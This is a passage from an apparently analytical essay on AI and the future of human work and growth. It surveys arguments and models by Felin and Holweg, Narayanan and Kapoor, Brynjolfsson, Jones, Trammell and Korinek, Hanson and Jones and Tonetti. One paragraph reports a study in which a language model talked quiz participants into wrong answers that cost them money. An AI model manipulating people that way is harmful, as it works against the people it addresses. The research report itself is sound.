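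Wilbur Wright had written that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother Orville obtained records of earlier attempts from the Smithsonian Institution and studied why each had failed. While LeConte had considered how much birds weighed, the Wrights watched how birds positioned their wings in a turn. They decided that they had to solve the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. To work on lift, they built a wind tunnel and measured how wings of different shapes performed at different angles. They found that the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had overestimated lift, and they used their own figures to design their wings. Felin and Holweg emphasise that nobody had these figures until the brothers' theory gave them a reason to run the tests.

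They doubt that a language model could have done the same. A model trained on everything written by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, would have learned from far more texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe than texts that put the Sun there. They expect it would have called Galileo deluded. It would also have been more likely to endorse astrology, which the astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended in print.

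The history of flight shows that a causal theory can beat simple extrapolation, but not that only people can have one. People also make the mistake that Felin and Holweg expect from a machine, as LeConte, Newcomb and Kelvin did. The Wrights also had some evidence that flight was possible, since Lilienthal had made around 2,000 glides before the one that killed him. Someone who asked which parts of the problem were already solved would have been more hopeful than someone who counted failures, and would still have been following the evidence. Felin and Holweg admit that they deliberately picked a case in which an unlikely belief turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether such a belief is a delusion.

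Other scholars have replied. In the debate in Chatterji and colleagues, Felipe Csaszar points out that people also learn only from past experience. He adds that AI systems could find new strategies by searching huge numbers of possibilities without reasoning as people do, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Karim Lakhani argues in the same debate that the Wright brothers built on 30 years of aviation research, and that most innovation combines existing ideas, which AI can do faster than people. *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (2024) shows that a model will defend an unorthodox belief if a user tells it to play a creative scientist. The review accepts that a model can't learn anything new about the world without acting on it, but argues that an experiment is a sequence of actions, which a model could learn to produce as it learns to produce a sequence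 of words.

The reply about experiments is stronger than the one about role-play. It is easy to defend any belief on request, but the Wrights' achievement was to choose a good belief and work out how to test it.

In his own contribution to the debate, Felin points to language models that researchers at the University of Zurich trained only on texts from before cut-off dates such as 1913. He says that these models repeat the beliefs of their time and can't reason about the future, but he doesn't describe any test of this. The models are tiny by current standards, so their failures would be weak evidence about larger models. His evidence about investors is better. In a study by Bonelli (2025), venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools invested more in companies that resembled past successes, and were less likely to back the unusual ones that became rare, major successes. This is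 a real drawback of relying on past data, although those tools were built to find patterns in past investments and couldn't propose or test a theory.

Some of Felin and Holweg's general claims were soon out of date. They wrote that a language model cannot solve new problems, and cited visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet as a test of this ability. Their article appeared online on 3 December 2024, and later that month the test's organisers reported that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5%. The machine proofs of 2026 are a clearer counterexample, since no model could have copied them from its training data. But Felin and Holweg had said in a footnote that they were describing past and current AI, and that future systems might reproduce the abilities they considered unique to people.

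More recent versions of the argument do not depend on proof. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, grants that AI has mastered statistical pattern-finding and is "rapidly conquering" formal proof. But he thinks it still lacks a way to come up with new explanations when data is scarce, as Einstein did with general relativity. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) tries to derive a formal limit on a model's usefulness to science from the dates of its training data. Such a limit may apply to a model that can only consult what it has read, but not necessarily to one that can order a wind-tunnel test and read the results.

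Two experiments give the narrower claim some support. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a small open model pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's, and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. The model was right 87% of the time when it could see the names and 48% when the names were disguised, which is no better than guessing. The researchers think it was recalling history instead of judging the explanations. But they used only one model and five cases, and the model still got the Einstein case right every time when the names were disguised. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on research problems drawn from 30 papers and found that they struggled with those published after their training data ended. If such agents keep improving on recent papers, the claim that they can't theorise will become hard to defend.

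Firms may adopt AI before this question is settled. The introductory essay to the strategy debate, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, however deep or shallow its reasoning. Financial firms handed trading decisions to algorithms once the algorithms had a better record, without first requiring proof that the algorithms understood markets. The essay predicts the same elsewhere if a firm can score decisions repeatedly, limit the damage from mistakes, say exactly what it wants and hold someone responsible.

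### When chance limits everyone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) give a different reason to expect people to remain competitive. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that chess is unusual because human limitations matter so much that a machine can far surpass the best player. In many other tasks, chance affects the result so much that nobody can do very well, and they think people are already close to the limit.

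They offer two predictions as tests, which the blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes in full. The first is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They are especially confident that AI will not outperform teams of people, and most confident when those teams have simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They don't say how large a lead would count as meaningful.

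Forecasters often measure their errors with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything anyone could know, a perfect forecaster says 70% and gets an average score of 0.21, while someone who says 60% gets an average of 0.22. The second forecaster is off by ten percentage points but scores only slightly worse, because chance accounts for nearly all the error in both cases. If skilled people are already this close to perfect, no machine can score much better than they do.

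But the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a machine finds a clue that nobody else has noticed and uses it to split the 70% events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance of happening and the other with a 45% chance. Its average score falls to about 0.15, well below the apparent limit. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need to show both that chance matters and that little useful information remains for a machine to find. The second claim may be true of elections, which thousands of people study closely, and less true of obscure events.

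The evidence since then has not settled the matter. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged that the best AI systems and the best people were about equally good at forecasting events in mid-2026, and expected the next year or two to show whether AI would pull ahead. But *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, said that events had already disproved both predictions or soon would.

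The evidence on persuasion looks worse for Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while either a person or a language model tried to influence their answers. The model was better at talking participants into wrong answers, which cost them money. However, the human persuaders were paid volunteers without special training, so the study does not quite meet Narayanan and Kapoor's condition.

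Even if both predictions hold, people could lose the work, because a machine that is only as good as a person can replace one if it is cheap enough. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast on the future of the common cold that an AI system made in five minutes for $8, and estimates that a team of human forecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep working for a separate reason. They think that organisations adopt new technology slowly and that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI. Kapoor has since found some agreement with people who expect much faster progress. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) expect AI to reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. A medical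 example in Prospect magazine fits this view. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but by 2025 the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction.

### Choosing not to build replacements

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that AI researchers have aimed too much at imitating people, partly because the Turing test rewards imitation. Machines that imitate people tend to replace them. Workers whom firms no longer need lose their bargaining power and eventually their political influence, so they cannot insist on a share of the wealth. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because those workers also lack the power to change the arrangement. Machines that extend what people can do create wealth as well, but the people remain necessary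 and can bargain for part of it. His argument does not assume that machines have any permanent weakness.

He also thinks imitation limits what society can gain. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, people would have had plenty of pottery and no need to herd sheep, but no vaccines or jet engines. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from doing new things. This is a good argument against automating only existing work, but it assumes people will be needed for the new work. A machine that can invent a vaccine creates something new without extending what any worker can do.

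Sourati and Evans (2022), in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, built a program to find what scientists would miss when looking for materials with useful properties, such as compounds that might treat a disease. The program uses published papers to give each possible pairing of material and property two scores. One score measures how plausible the pairing is, based on how similarly the papers use the two terms. The other measures how far apart the two are in a network of papers, authors and topics, because scientists are unlikely to connect things that no colleague has worked on. A setting between −1 and 1 controls how the program combines the scores. Negative values favour ideas that scientists would probably have anyway, and positive values favour ideas they would probably miss.

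When Sourati and Evans used higher settings, scientists later published fewer of the program's suggestions and usually took longer to reach the ones they did publish. Unpublished ideas might be bad, so the researchers checked them with physical calculations and databases of protein interactions, which were available for about 45% of the properties. Average quality did not drop until the setting reached about 0.4, and for some properties the suggestions scored better than scientists' own published discoveries. The best range was usually 0.2 to 0.3. These scores only estimate how promising the suggestions are, and nobody had yet made the materials or tried the treatments.

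The experiment also partly counters Felin and Holweg's argument, since a program trained only on past papers produced plausible ideas that scientists were not pursuing. But it does not show that scientists remain necessary. The same program imitates scientists when someone turns the setting down, so its designers choose how to divide the work.

Others want to protect people's reasoning even when a machine could supply the answer. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, worries that people will increasingly defer to AI as problems become more complex and AI's methods become harder to follow. He recommends tools that stop short of a conclusion, such as one that lists the evidence for and against a doctor's own hypothesis without recommending a diagnosis. This might keep the doctor's skills sharp, but the patient could get a worse diagnosis if the machine's would have been more accurate.

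Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue for public policies to steer AI towards helping workers. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), the three economists say that firms put too much effort into automation, and that the US tax system encourages this by taxing wages more heavily than equipment and software. They want equal tax rates, a greater say for workers in how employers use AI, and more public funding for tools that complement people, such as tools that would help teachers adapt lessons to each pupil or help electricians and nurses handle harder problems.

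A tool that raises wages also makes it more profitable to replace the people who use it. Suppose a new tool makes accountants so productive that firms bid their pay up from 40 to 60 dollars an hour. A machine that could do an hour of their work, including using the tool, for 50 dollars was not worth buying at the old wage but is at the new one. The tool's designers may have wanted to help accountants, but they cannot stop another company from selling the machine. Economists have modeled this effect, in which high wages induce automation.

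If lower taxes on employment cut the cost of an accountant to 48 dollars an hour, the firm would keep the accountant. But the price of the machine will probably keep falling, so the government would have to keep cutting those taxes or start taxing the machine. A law requiring an accountant's signature would be more durable, as long as the government is willing to accept higher costs and competition from countries without such a law. Governments can therefore make pro-worker AI more common, but designers' good intentions are not enough, and some of the largest developers do not have that intention. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines the technology it is trying to build as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

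### Which arguments needed a gap in ability

The arguments about driving, tacit knowledge and intuition depended on machines being unable to learn what people could not explain. Machines can now learn much of this from examples, so these arguments no longer give a general reason to expect people to keep non-routine work. Autor, Levy and Murnane's findings about earlier computers still stand, but they are not a reliable basis for predicting the effects of AI, which can do tasks those computers could not. Felin and Holweg's argument also depends on a gap between human and machine abilities. That gap has closed for problems that a machine can solve by reasoning alone, but the evidence is still mixed for problems that require someone to propose a new causal theory and test it in the world.

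Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions would hold even if machines matched people at everything, and would fail only if machines became much better than people.

The arguments about authority and design would apply even to a machine that reasoned perfectly. Someone would still have to decide whose interests it should serve, and workers without bargaining power would still be at risk. These are reasons for people to stay involved, but whether they do depends on laws, prices and what customers will accept.

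Even a small gap in machines' abilities could keep human work valuable if the tasks left to people are weak links, which limit total output however well machines do the rest.

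## Economic models in which machines can replace human labour

Trammell and Korinek's survey of growth and wages, published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. It is one of two economic works that people often mistake for forecasts that AI will outperform human reasoning.

In the other, *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In the working paper of the same name, Jones (2023) writes that it is "within the realm of possibility" that AI could exceed human intelligence at many cognitive tasks. He then assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, which he describes as giving it the benefit of the doubt. His model has no workers or wages, and its results would be the same if AI reached that growth rate only by helping human scientists. It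 therefore provides no evidence about whether machines will replace people.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute at the AI developer Anthropic, describes three scenarios in which AI raises output in 2030 by 1.6%, 8.3% or 32%. The paper does not assign probabilities to these scenarios either.

### How much extinction risk would growth justify?

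Jones imagines a society that must choose how many years to run an AI. Each year the AI runs, there is a 1% chance that everyone dies, and consumption grows by 10%, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years.

Whether to keep running the AI depends on what a year of life is worth. Jones uses a typical American figure of about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10% from then on. It also brings a 1% chance of losing all future years of life, each worth six years of consumption, so the expected loss is 6%. This is less than the gain, so the AI is worth running. But as people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so the value of a year of life rises faster than consumption. Once it reaches ten times consumption, the expected loss is also 10%, and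 society should stop running the AI.

How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under log utility, a common assumption in economics, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. People should then stop only once they are 55 times as rich, which takes 40 years and carries about a one in three chance of extinction along the way.

If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and society should never turn the AI on. The result also changes with the more sharply curved utility function that economists often assume, in which extra consumption loses its value faster and well-being has a ceiling. In Jones's main example of this kind, well-being today is 6 and could never exceed 7, even with infinite consumption. Society should then stop using the AI after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by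 57% and the total risk has reached 4%.

Jones also considers an AI that makes consumption infinite at once but carries a one-time risk of extinction. With the same ceiling on well-being, the risk is worth taking only if it is below about 7%. If the AI also raised life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would rise to about 30%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

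In Jones's model, doubling the assumed risk from 1% to 2% can change the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. Jones writes that both figures are "completely made up", so the one-in-three result is neither an estimate of the danger nor his advice.

### How the labour share can fall to zero

Trammell and Korinek begin with a production function, a formula for how much an economy produces from its inputs. In theirs, the inputs are labour (L) and capital (K), which includes machines, buildings and software. Two more terms measure how productive each unit of input is, A for capital and B for labour.

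The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is currently one or below, so capital is of limited use without people. A delivery firm with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh van. Firms can build more vans but not more drivers, so labour is the scarce input, and lasting growth has to come from making each worker more productive, which means raising B. In rich countries, B has grown by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution, while capital has grown in step with output and the labour share has stayed roughly constant.

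If the vans can drive themselves, the firm no longer needs a driver for each one. When machines are perfect substitutes for people in all work, the production function becomes

Y = AK + BL

where Y is output. Each machine now adds to output whether or not there is a worker to use it, and some of that output pays for more machines. In this simple version, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is constant, the economy grows at a steady and probably rapid rate. If A rises, growth speeds up, so that the machines might double in number one year and triple the next.

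The labour share is BL divided by total output. Suppose that people produce 60 units of output and machines produce 40, and that the machines' output then grows by 10% a year while the people's stays the same. After 30 years the machines produce about 700 units, and the labour share has fallen from 60% to 8%. After 60 years the labour share is 0.5%, and total output is more than 100 times what it was at the start. Workers still produce and earn 60 units between them, so their pay has neither fallen nor risen.

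Rapid growth can leave the labour share intact in one special case, where machines can build more machines without human help and the elasticity of substitution between people and machines in making consumer goods stays at exactly one. People then keep a constant share of the income from consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends so heavily on that exact value.

### Why wages could go either way

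Wages rise if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people. With an elasticity of substitution of two, for example, wages grow with the square root of output when the growth comes from capital. If output rises 100-fold, wages rise tenfold, even though labour's share of income falls from 60% to 6%.

Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages are unchanged once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group, but those who compete most directly with the newcomers may lose. The most extreme scenario in Korinek and colleagues follows this second pattern. By 2030, wages in management, professional, sales and office jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other jobs are 34% higher. The scenario excludes rapid progress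 in robotics, which would threaten many of those other jobs.

Machines can lower wages overall by drawing capital away from workers, although the comparison with immigration may suggest that they never can. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, robots make some goods alone, and people make others using equipment. Investors put their money wherever it earns most. When robots improve, a warehouse owner who would have bought forklifts for the staff buys robots instead. The staff are as skilled as before, but they have less equipment, so they produce less and earn less.

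If equipment receives a third of the income from production that uses human workers, a fourfold improvement in robots halves wages unless something else makes the workers more productive. For wages to keep rising, the technology that people use would have to improve more than half as fast as the robots.

The effects of automation also depend on who owns the machines. In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) assume that only capitalists and skilled workers save, so unskilled workers own no robots. They find that automation increases both growth and inequality across a range of assumptions about the labour market.

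### Hanson's model of machine labour

Economists were modelling the replacement of human labour by machines long before language models existed. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (written in about 2001), the economist Robin Hanson tried to explain how computers could raise wages for decades and then make them collapse. He divided the economy into many jobs, each more valuable when the others are done well. Firms use a person or a computer for each job, whichever is cheaper, and people have a bigger advantage in some jobs than in others.

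In Hanson's model, while computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs that suit them best. This makes people in the other jobs more productive, so wages rise with the economy. As computers get cheaper, they take over jobs in which people have a larger advantage. Once computers do most jobs, the loss of work outweighs the gain in productivity, and wages fall about as fast as the price of computers. Hanson assumed that this price halves every two years, which would shrink a $60,000 salary to less than $2,000 in ten years. Korinek and Suh later found a similar rise and fall in wages in a model with many tasks.

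With figures Hanson considered conservative, economic growth would rise from 4.3% a year to 45%, and output would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Computers could also take over jobs quickly. In one example, they go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years, even though people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job that is hard to automate as in one that is easy.

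Hanson described two ways for people to prosper. If they owned a fixed share of the capital, their incomes would rise rapidly while their wages collapsed. Alternatively, customers could prefer to be served by a person. If this preference kept the labour share at 5%, wages would rise with output, and the economy would still double every 27 months.

Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, religious services, sport and the arts as work for which people may keep paying other people. They point out that cars and motorboats replaced horses and sailboats for most purposes, but total spending on horses and sailboats has never come close to zero. They admit, however, that economic theory can't predict what such old-fashioned services will be worth. In Hanson's model, wages rise or collapse depending on the size of this demand, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

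Hanson also cited his own extrapolation of past growth, which predicted that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years in about 2025. He warned that the date was very uncertain, and it turned out to be wrong. The model doesn't depend on that date, because in the model computers take over jobs whenever they become cheap enough.

### Replacement without better machines

Rising wages can also lead firms to replace people with machines, as when the accountants' pay rise made a machine worth buying. Trammell and Korinek apply this reasoning to the whole economy, and it holds even if the machines never improve.

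Suppose a robot able to do any job costs $1 million and never gets better or cheaper. A firm with $1 million to invest can buy the robot, which gives it one more worker, or buy more equipment for its existing staff. At first the equipment is the better investment. But as the economy grows, an extra worker becomes more valuable, while the return on equipment stays about the same.

If a third of all income goes to equipment, the robot becomes the better investment once the economy has more than $500,000 of equipment per worker. An economy that starts with $125,000 per worker and adds 2% a year reaches that level in about 70 years. After that, accumulating capital no longer raises wages, because firms respond to scarce labour by buying robots. General improvements in technology still raise wages, unless robots improve more than three times as fast.

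Trammell and Korinek conclude from this argument that rapid growth and a plummeting labour share "will likely prevail at some point in the future". This is the closest they come to a forecast, but it has no date, and it assumes that a machine that can do all work is possible at some price and that wages will keep rising until firms want to buy it. If they are right, governments could delay replacement by steering technology towards helping workers, as Brynjolfsson hopes, but would find it very hard to prevent it for ever.

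### What land does to growth and wages

Even an economy run by robots needs land, energy and minerals. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed quantity of natural resources to their model, which they call land for short. In the long run, the economy then grows at a rate of

growth in technology ÷ (1 − capital share)

where the capital share is the part of income that goes to inputs people can make more of. Today this is about 33%. If technology improves by 1% a year, the economy grows by about 1.5%. Once machines can do all the work, labour is no longer a scarce input, and only land is in fixed supply. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income today, so the capital share would rise to about 95%. The same 1% improvement in technology would then produce growth of 20% a year.

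A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1.5% if the capital share is 33%, and by 20% if it is 95%. The difference comes from reinvestment. Output first rises by 1%, and if people save a constant fraction of it, the capital stock also grows by 1%. With a capital share of 33%, this extra capital adds another 0.33% to output, the next round adds 0.11%, and later rounds add little. With a capital share of 95%, the rounds add 0.95%, then 0.90%, and shrink much more slowly.

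The 20% figure assumes that land's share of income stays at 5% however many machines there are, which requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between land and everything else. If land is harder to replace than that, its share will rise as the number of machines grows. Growth would fall to 5% a year if the share reached 20%, and to 2% if it reached 50%. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is a long way off, since people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. They also cite evidence that energy is hard to replace in the short run but easier over time. These points support a long period of fast growth more strongly than they support any particular rate.

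Adding land to the model makes the outlook for wages worse, because each additional machine leaves less land for every other machine and worker. If machines are perfect substitutes for people and only the machines improve, wages fall towards zero. If they are imperfect substitutes, wages can still rise, but only when the elasticity of substitution is low enough. With a capital share of 95%, the limit is an elasticity of 20. Today's elasticity is far below that, at one or less, but the elasticity for a machine that could do everything a person can might well exceed it.

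### Automating research alone

Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy in which machines can do research but people are still needed to produce goods and services. Here they address whether each round of improvement takes less time than the one before, a question I. J. Good left open in his argument for an intelligence explosion.

The answer depends on two parameters. The first measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances. The second measures how well researchers work in parallel. It is below one if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. Economists find it hard to measure the two separately, but they can estimate the ratio of the second to the first. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of one third for the whole economy, from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and others.

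With a ratio of one third, research effort has to increase eightfold each time technology doubles to keep technology improving at the same rate. If machines do the research, the resources for it grow with the economy. But when technology doubles, output only doubles, and so does the number of machines available for research. Research effort therefore doubles when it needs to increase eightfold, and progress slows. Automated research would still raise long-run growth in technology from one third of the rate of population growth to one half. If the population grew by 1% a year, technology growth would rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

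AI could also provide a large temporary boost. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The combined computing power of these chips has been doubling about every ten months. But with a ratio of one third, even ten times as much research effort would eventually make technology only about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been. The boost would matter more if it helped people develop robots that could take over production.

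The estimate of one third may be too low for AI. The average ability of researchers has probably declined as more people have gone into research, but a company can run any number of copies of its best model. Trammell and Korinek cite a study that corrects for this decline and finds a ratio of about three fifths. AI developers can also build larger systems, while human researchers have to communicate between separate brains.

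The ratio also varies between fields. The efficiency of computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the number of people working to improve it, which implies a ratio of about five. In AI software, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has roughly halved each year, which means efficiency has roughly doubled. The number of researchers has grown a little more slowly than efficiency, so the ratio is above one.

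| Field | Estimated ratio | Research effort needed each time technology doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 1/3 | 8 times as much |
| Whole economy, corrected for researchers' ability | about 3/5 | 3.2 times as much |
| AI software | above 1 | less than twice as much |
| Computer chips | about 5 | 1.15 times as much |

Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many virtual researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling in efficiency requires less than twice the research effort, it will take less time than the last, and growth will be explosive. Both software and chips appear to meet this condition.

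But these estimates attribute all the progress to researchers. Chip designers also benefited from advances in other industries, and AI researchers had far more computing power for their experiments each year. If some of the progress came from these sources, the true ratios are lower. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates the ratio for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The plausible values range from below one to above one, and the data on research effort and results are poor, so the software figure is not settled.

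Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three feedback loops that could keep AI progress accelerating. Based on qualitative arguments, it judges that there is roughly a 50% chance that better software alone would be enough, 65% for better chip technology alone, and 80% for producing more chips. The order makes sense because doubling chip production does not require new ideas. But automating that production would also require machines to do a great deal of physical work.

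### When the feedback loops combine

Machines are unlikely to do only research for long, though that case is useful for understanding the model. Trammell and Korinek show that automating research and automating production reinforce each other. If machines do all the research, growth becomes explosive even with a ratio of one third, provided that capital's share of income from production rises from about one third today to above two thirds. People could therefore still be receiving almost a third of all income when growth became explosive.

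*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one field makes research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. Real growth can't become infinite, so something the model leaves out would have to stop it first.

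Korinek and colleagues reach a very different result for the period to 2030, although Korinek is an author of both papers. In all three of their scenarios, including the extreme one in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1%. They argue that the gain is small because research still depends on physical tasks, such as running a laboratory, which AI does not speed up in their model. They also leave out some of the feedback that drives the six-year simulation, and say that their figure is probably a lower bound. The two results are therefore compatible, and the gap between them shows how strongly such forecasts depend on how soon machines can do the physical parts of research.

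Other obstacles would remain even if machines could do every part of research. Some experiments can't start until others have finished, so adding researchers may stop helping beyond a certain point. Trammell and Korinek point out that the data can't rule this out, because the ratio of the two parameters can be one third whether both are high or both are close to zero. Researchers may also need information that comes only from using a technology in the real world, and no number of brilliant AI researchers could produce it faster than the economy grows.

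The need for profit could also limit the pace of research. A company that spends heavily on a better product expects to sell it for several years before a rival overtakes it. If AI shortened that lead to a few weeks, the investment might no longer be profitable, and research would slow down even though the machines could go faster. This limit applies mainly to research done for profit, so governments competing for military advantage might carry on regardless.

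### Whether economic data would give a warning

Trammell and Korinek find no sign in the data up to 2025 that any of these transformations had begun. Capital and labour were still gross complements, growth was not speeding up, and computers' share of the capital stock was not rising rapidly. This is good evidence that machines had not started to replace labour across the economy as a whole.

Ordinary economic statistics are much weaker evidence about the automation of research than about automation in the wider economy. AI companies could multiply their virtual researchers inside existing data centres long before the results affected national output, and spending on all information-processing equipment is less than 2% of the American economy. In models where automated research leads to explosive growth, growth looks almost normal until shortly before it takes off, so one would expect ordinary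 statistics whether or not these models are right.

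## Economic models in which remaining human tasks limit growth

Most jobs involve many tasks, and AI can take over some of them while people keep the others. Models with one kind of labour and one kind of capital leave this out, because they treat machines as either a replacement for people or a complement to them. Economists therefore often model the economy as a long list of tasks. Machines and people are substitutes within each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so doing more of one task hardly makes up for doing too little of another.

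In such an economy, AI replaces some workers while complementing others. If a law firm starts using AI to draft contracts, the AI replaces the junior lawyers who used to draft them. But the partner who negotiates the contracts becomes more valuable, because the firm can take on more clients and each client needs a negotiator.

Negotiation has become the firm's weak link. Economists took the idea of a weak link from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Cold weather had made its O-rings, the rubber seals between two parts, brittle enough to leak, and the shuttle exploded. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) retells the story to explain why the slowest part of a process can matter more than the fastest.

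Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in 2019, treating it as the latest stage in more than 200 years of automation. In slides that restate their argument, Jones (2025) says that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" rather than on what we already do well. The three economists also found that growth could explode if machines did every task in production and research.

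### Output when machines do most tasks

Suppose that people start out doing every task, that all tasks matter equally, and that the elasticity across tasks is 0.5. Output then behaves like the average speed of a car journey. If a driver covers two equal stretches of road at 50 miles an hour, and the first stretch suddenly takes no time at all, the average speed for the journey only doubles, to 100. Likewise, if machines do half of the tasks in unlimited amounts, output doubles. But the people who used to do those tasks can now help with the other half. The remaining work goes twice as fast, so output doubles again, to four times its starting level. The general formula is

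output = labour ÷ (share of tasks that people still do)²

When machines do 90% of tasks, output is 100 times its starting level, and at 95% it is 400 times. Going from 90% to 95% therefore quadruples output, as automating the first half of all tasks did.

In this example, machines are unlimited and so cheap that their owners earn nothing, so all income goes to workers and wages rise as fast as output. The formula no longer applies once machines do everything, because output then doesn't depend on people.

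The gains are far smaller if AI perfects only a small part of the economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) consider how much GDP would rise if software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP, became unlimited. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, GDP would rise by about 2% (a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.02)). With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, it would rise by less than 1%.

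They repeat the calculation for cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by just under 20%. The gain depends heavily on the elasticity. It would be 50% at 0.5, and GDP would more than triple at 0.75.

This calculation also assumes that nobody moves to the remaining tasks, as workers did in the first example. If the displaced workers took other jobs and did them as well as the people already in them, the same model would give a gain of about 48%. Some would need years of retraining, so the smaller figure may be closer to the truth at first and the larger one later.

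Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for choosing a low elasticity. First, most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below one, and in their model the elasticity across tasks must be lower still. Second, the share of income that goes to the owners of computers and other information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily substitute for other things, that share should have grown.

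### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to work out how much automation contributed to American growth. They study growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by additional equipment or by more or better-educated workers. In private business, total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023.

A firm switches from a person to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The firm gains later, because machines keep improving while people hardly do. A farmer who replaced hand threshing with the first machine that was barely worth buying gained little that year, but benefited from each better machine that followed.

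To measure this gain, Jones and Tonetti have to separate the effect of people getting better at their tasks from the effect of machines taking over some tasks and leaving people to concentrate on fewer. The official data show only the combined effect on labour productivity, an increase of 2.3% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.3, concentrating people on fewer tasks would raise labour productivity by 1.7% ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4% a year. This accounts for the whole increase, which implies that people did not get better at their tasks. They find this believable, since a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix or writing an essay than a graduate in 1950 was.

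This step requires Jones and Tonetti's assumption that, on average, newly automated tasks had used at least as much labour as the tasks that people kept. If firms had automated tasks that employed hardly anyone, automation would have freed few people for other work. They defend the assumption by citing Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. For example, clerks spent many hours on long calculations, which machines took over early.

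No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. It listed essential tasks in each industry, leaving out any that people could not in principle do, and estimated how far firms had automated each task at different dates. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

Finally, they calculate that at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. The automated tasks would have become ever cheaper, but the other tasks would have limited output.

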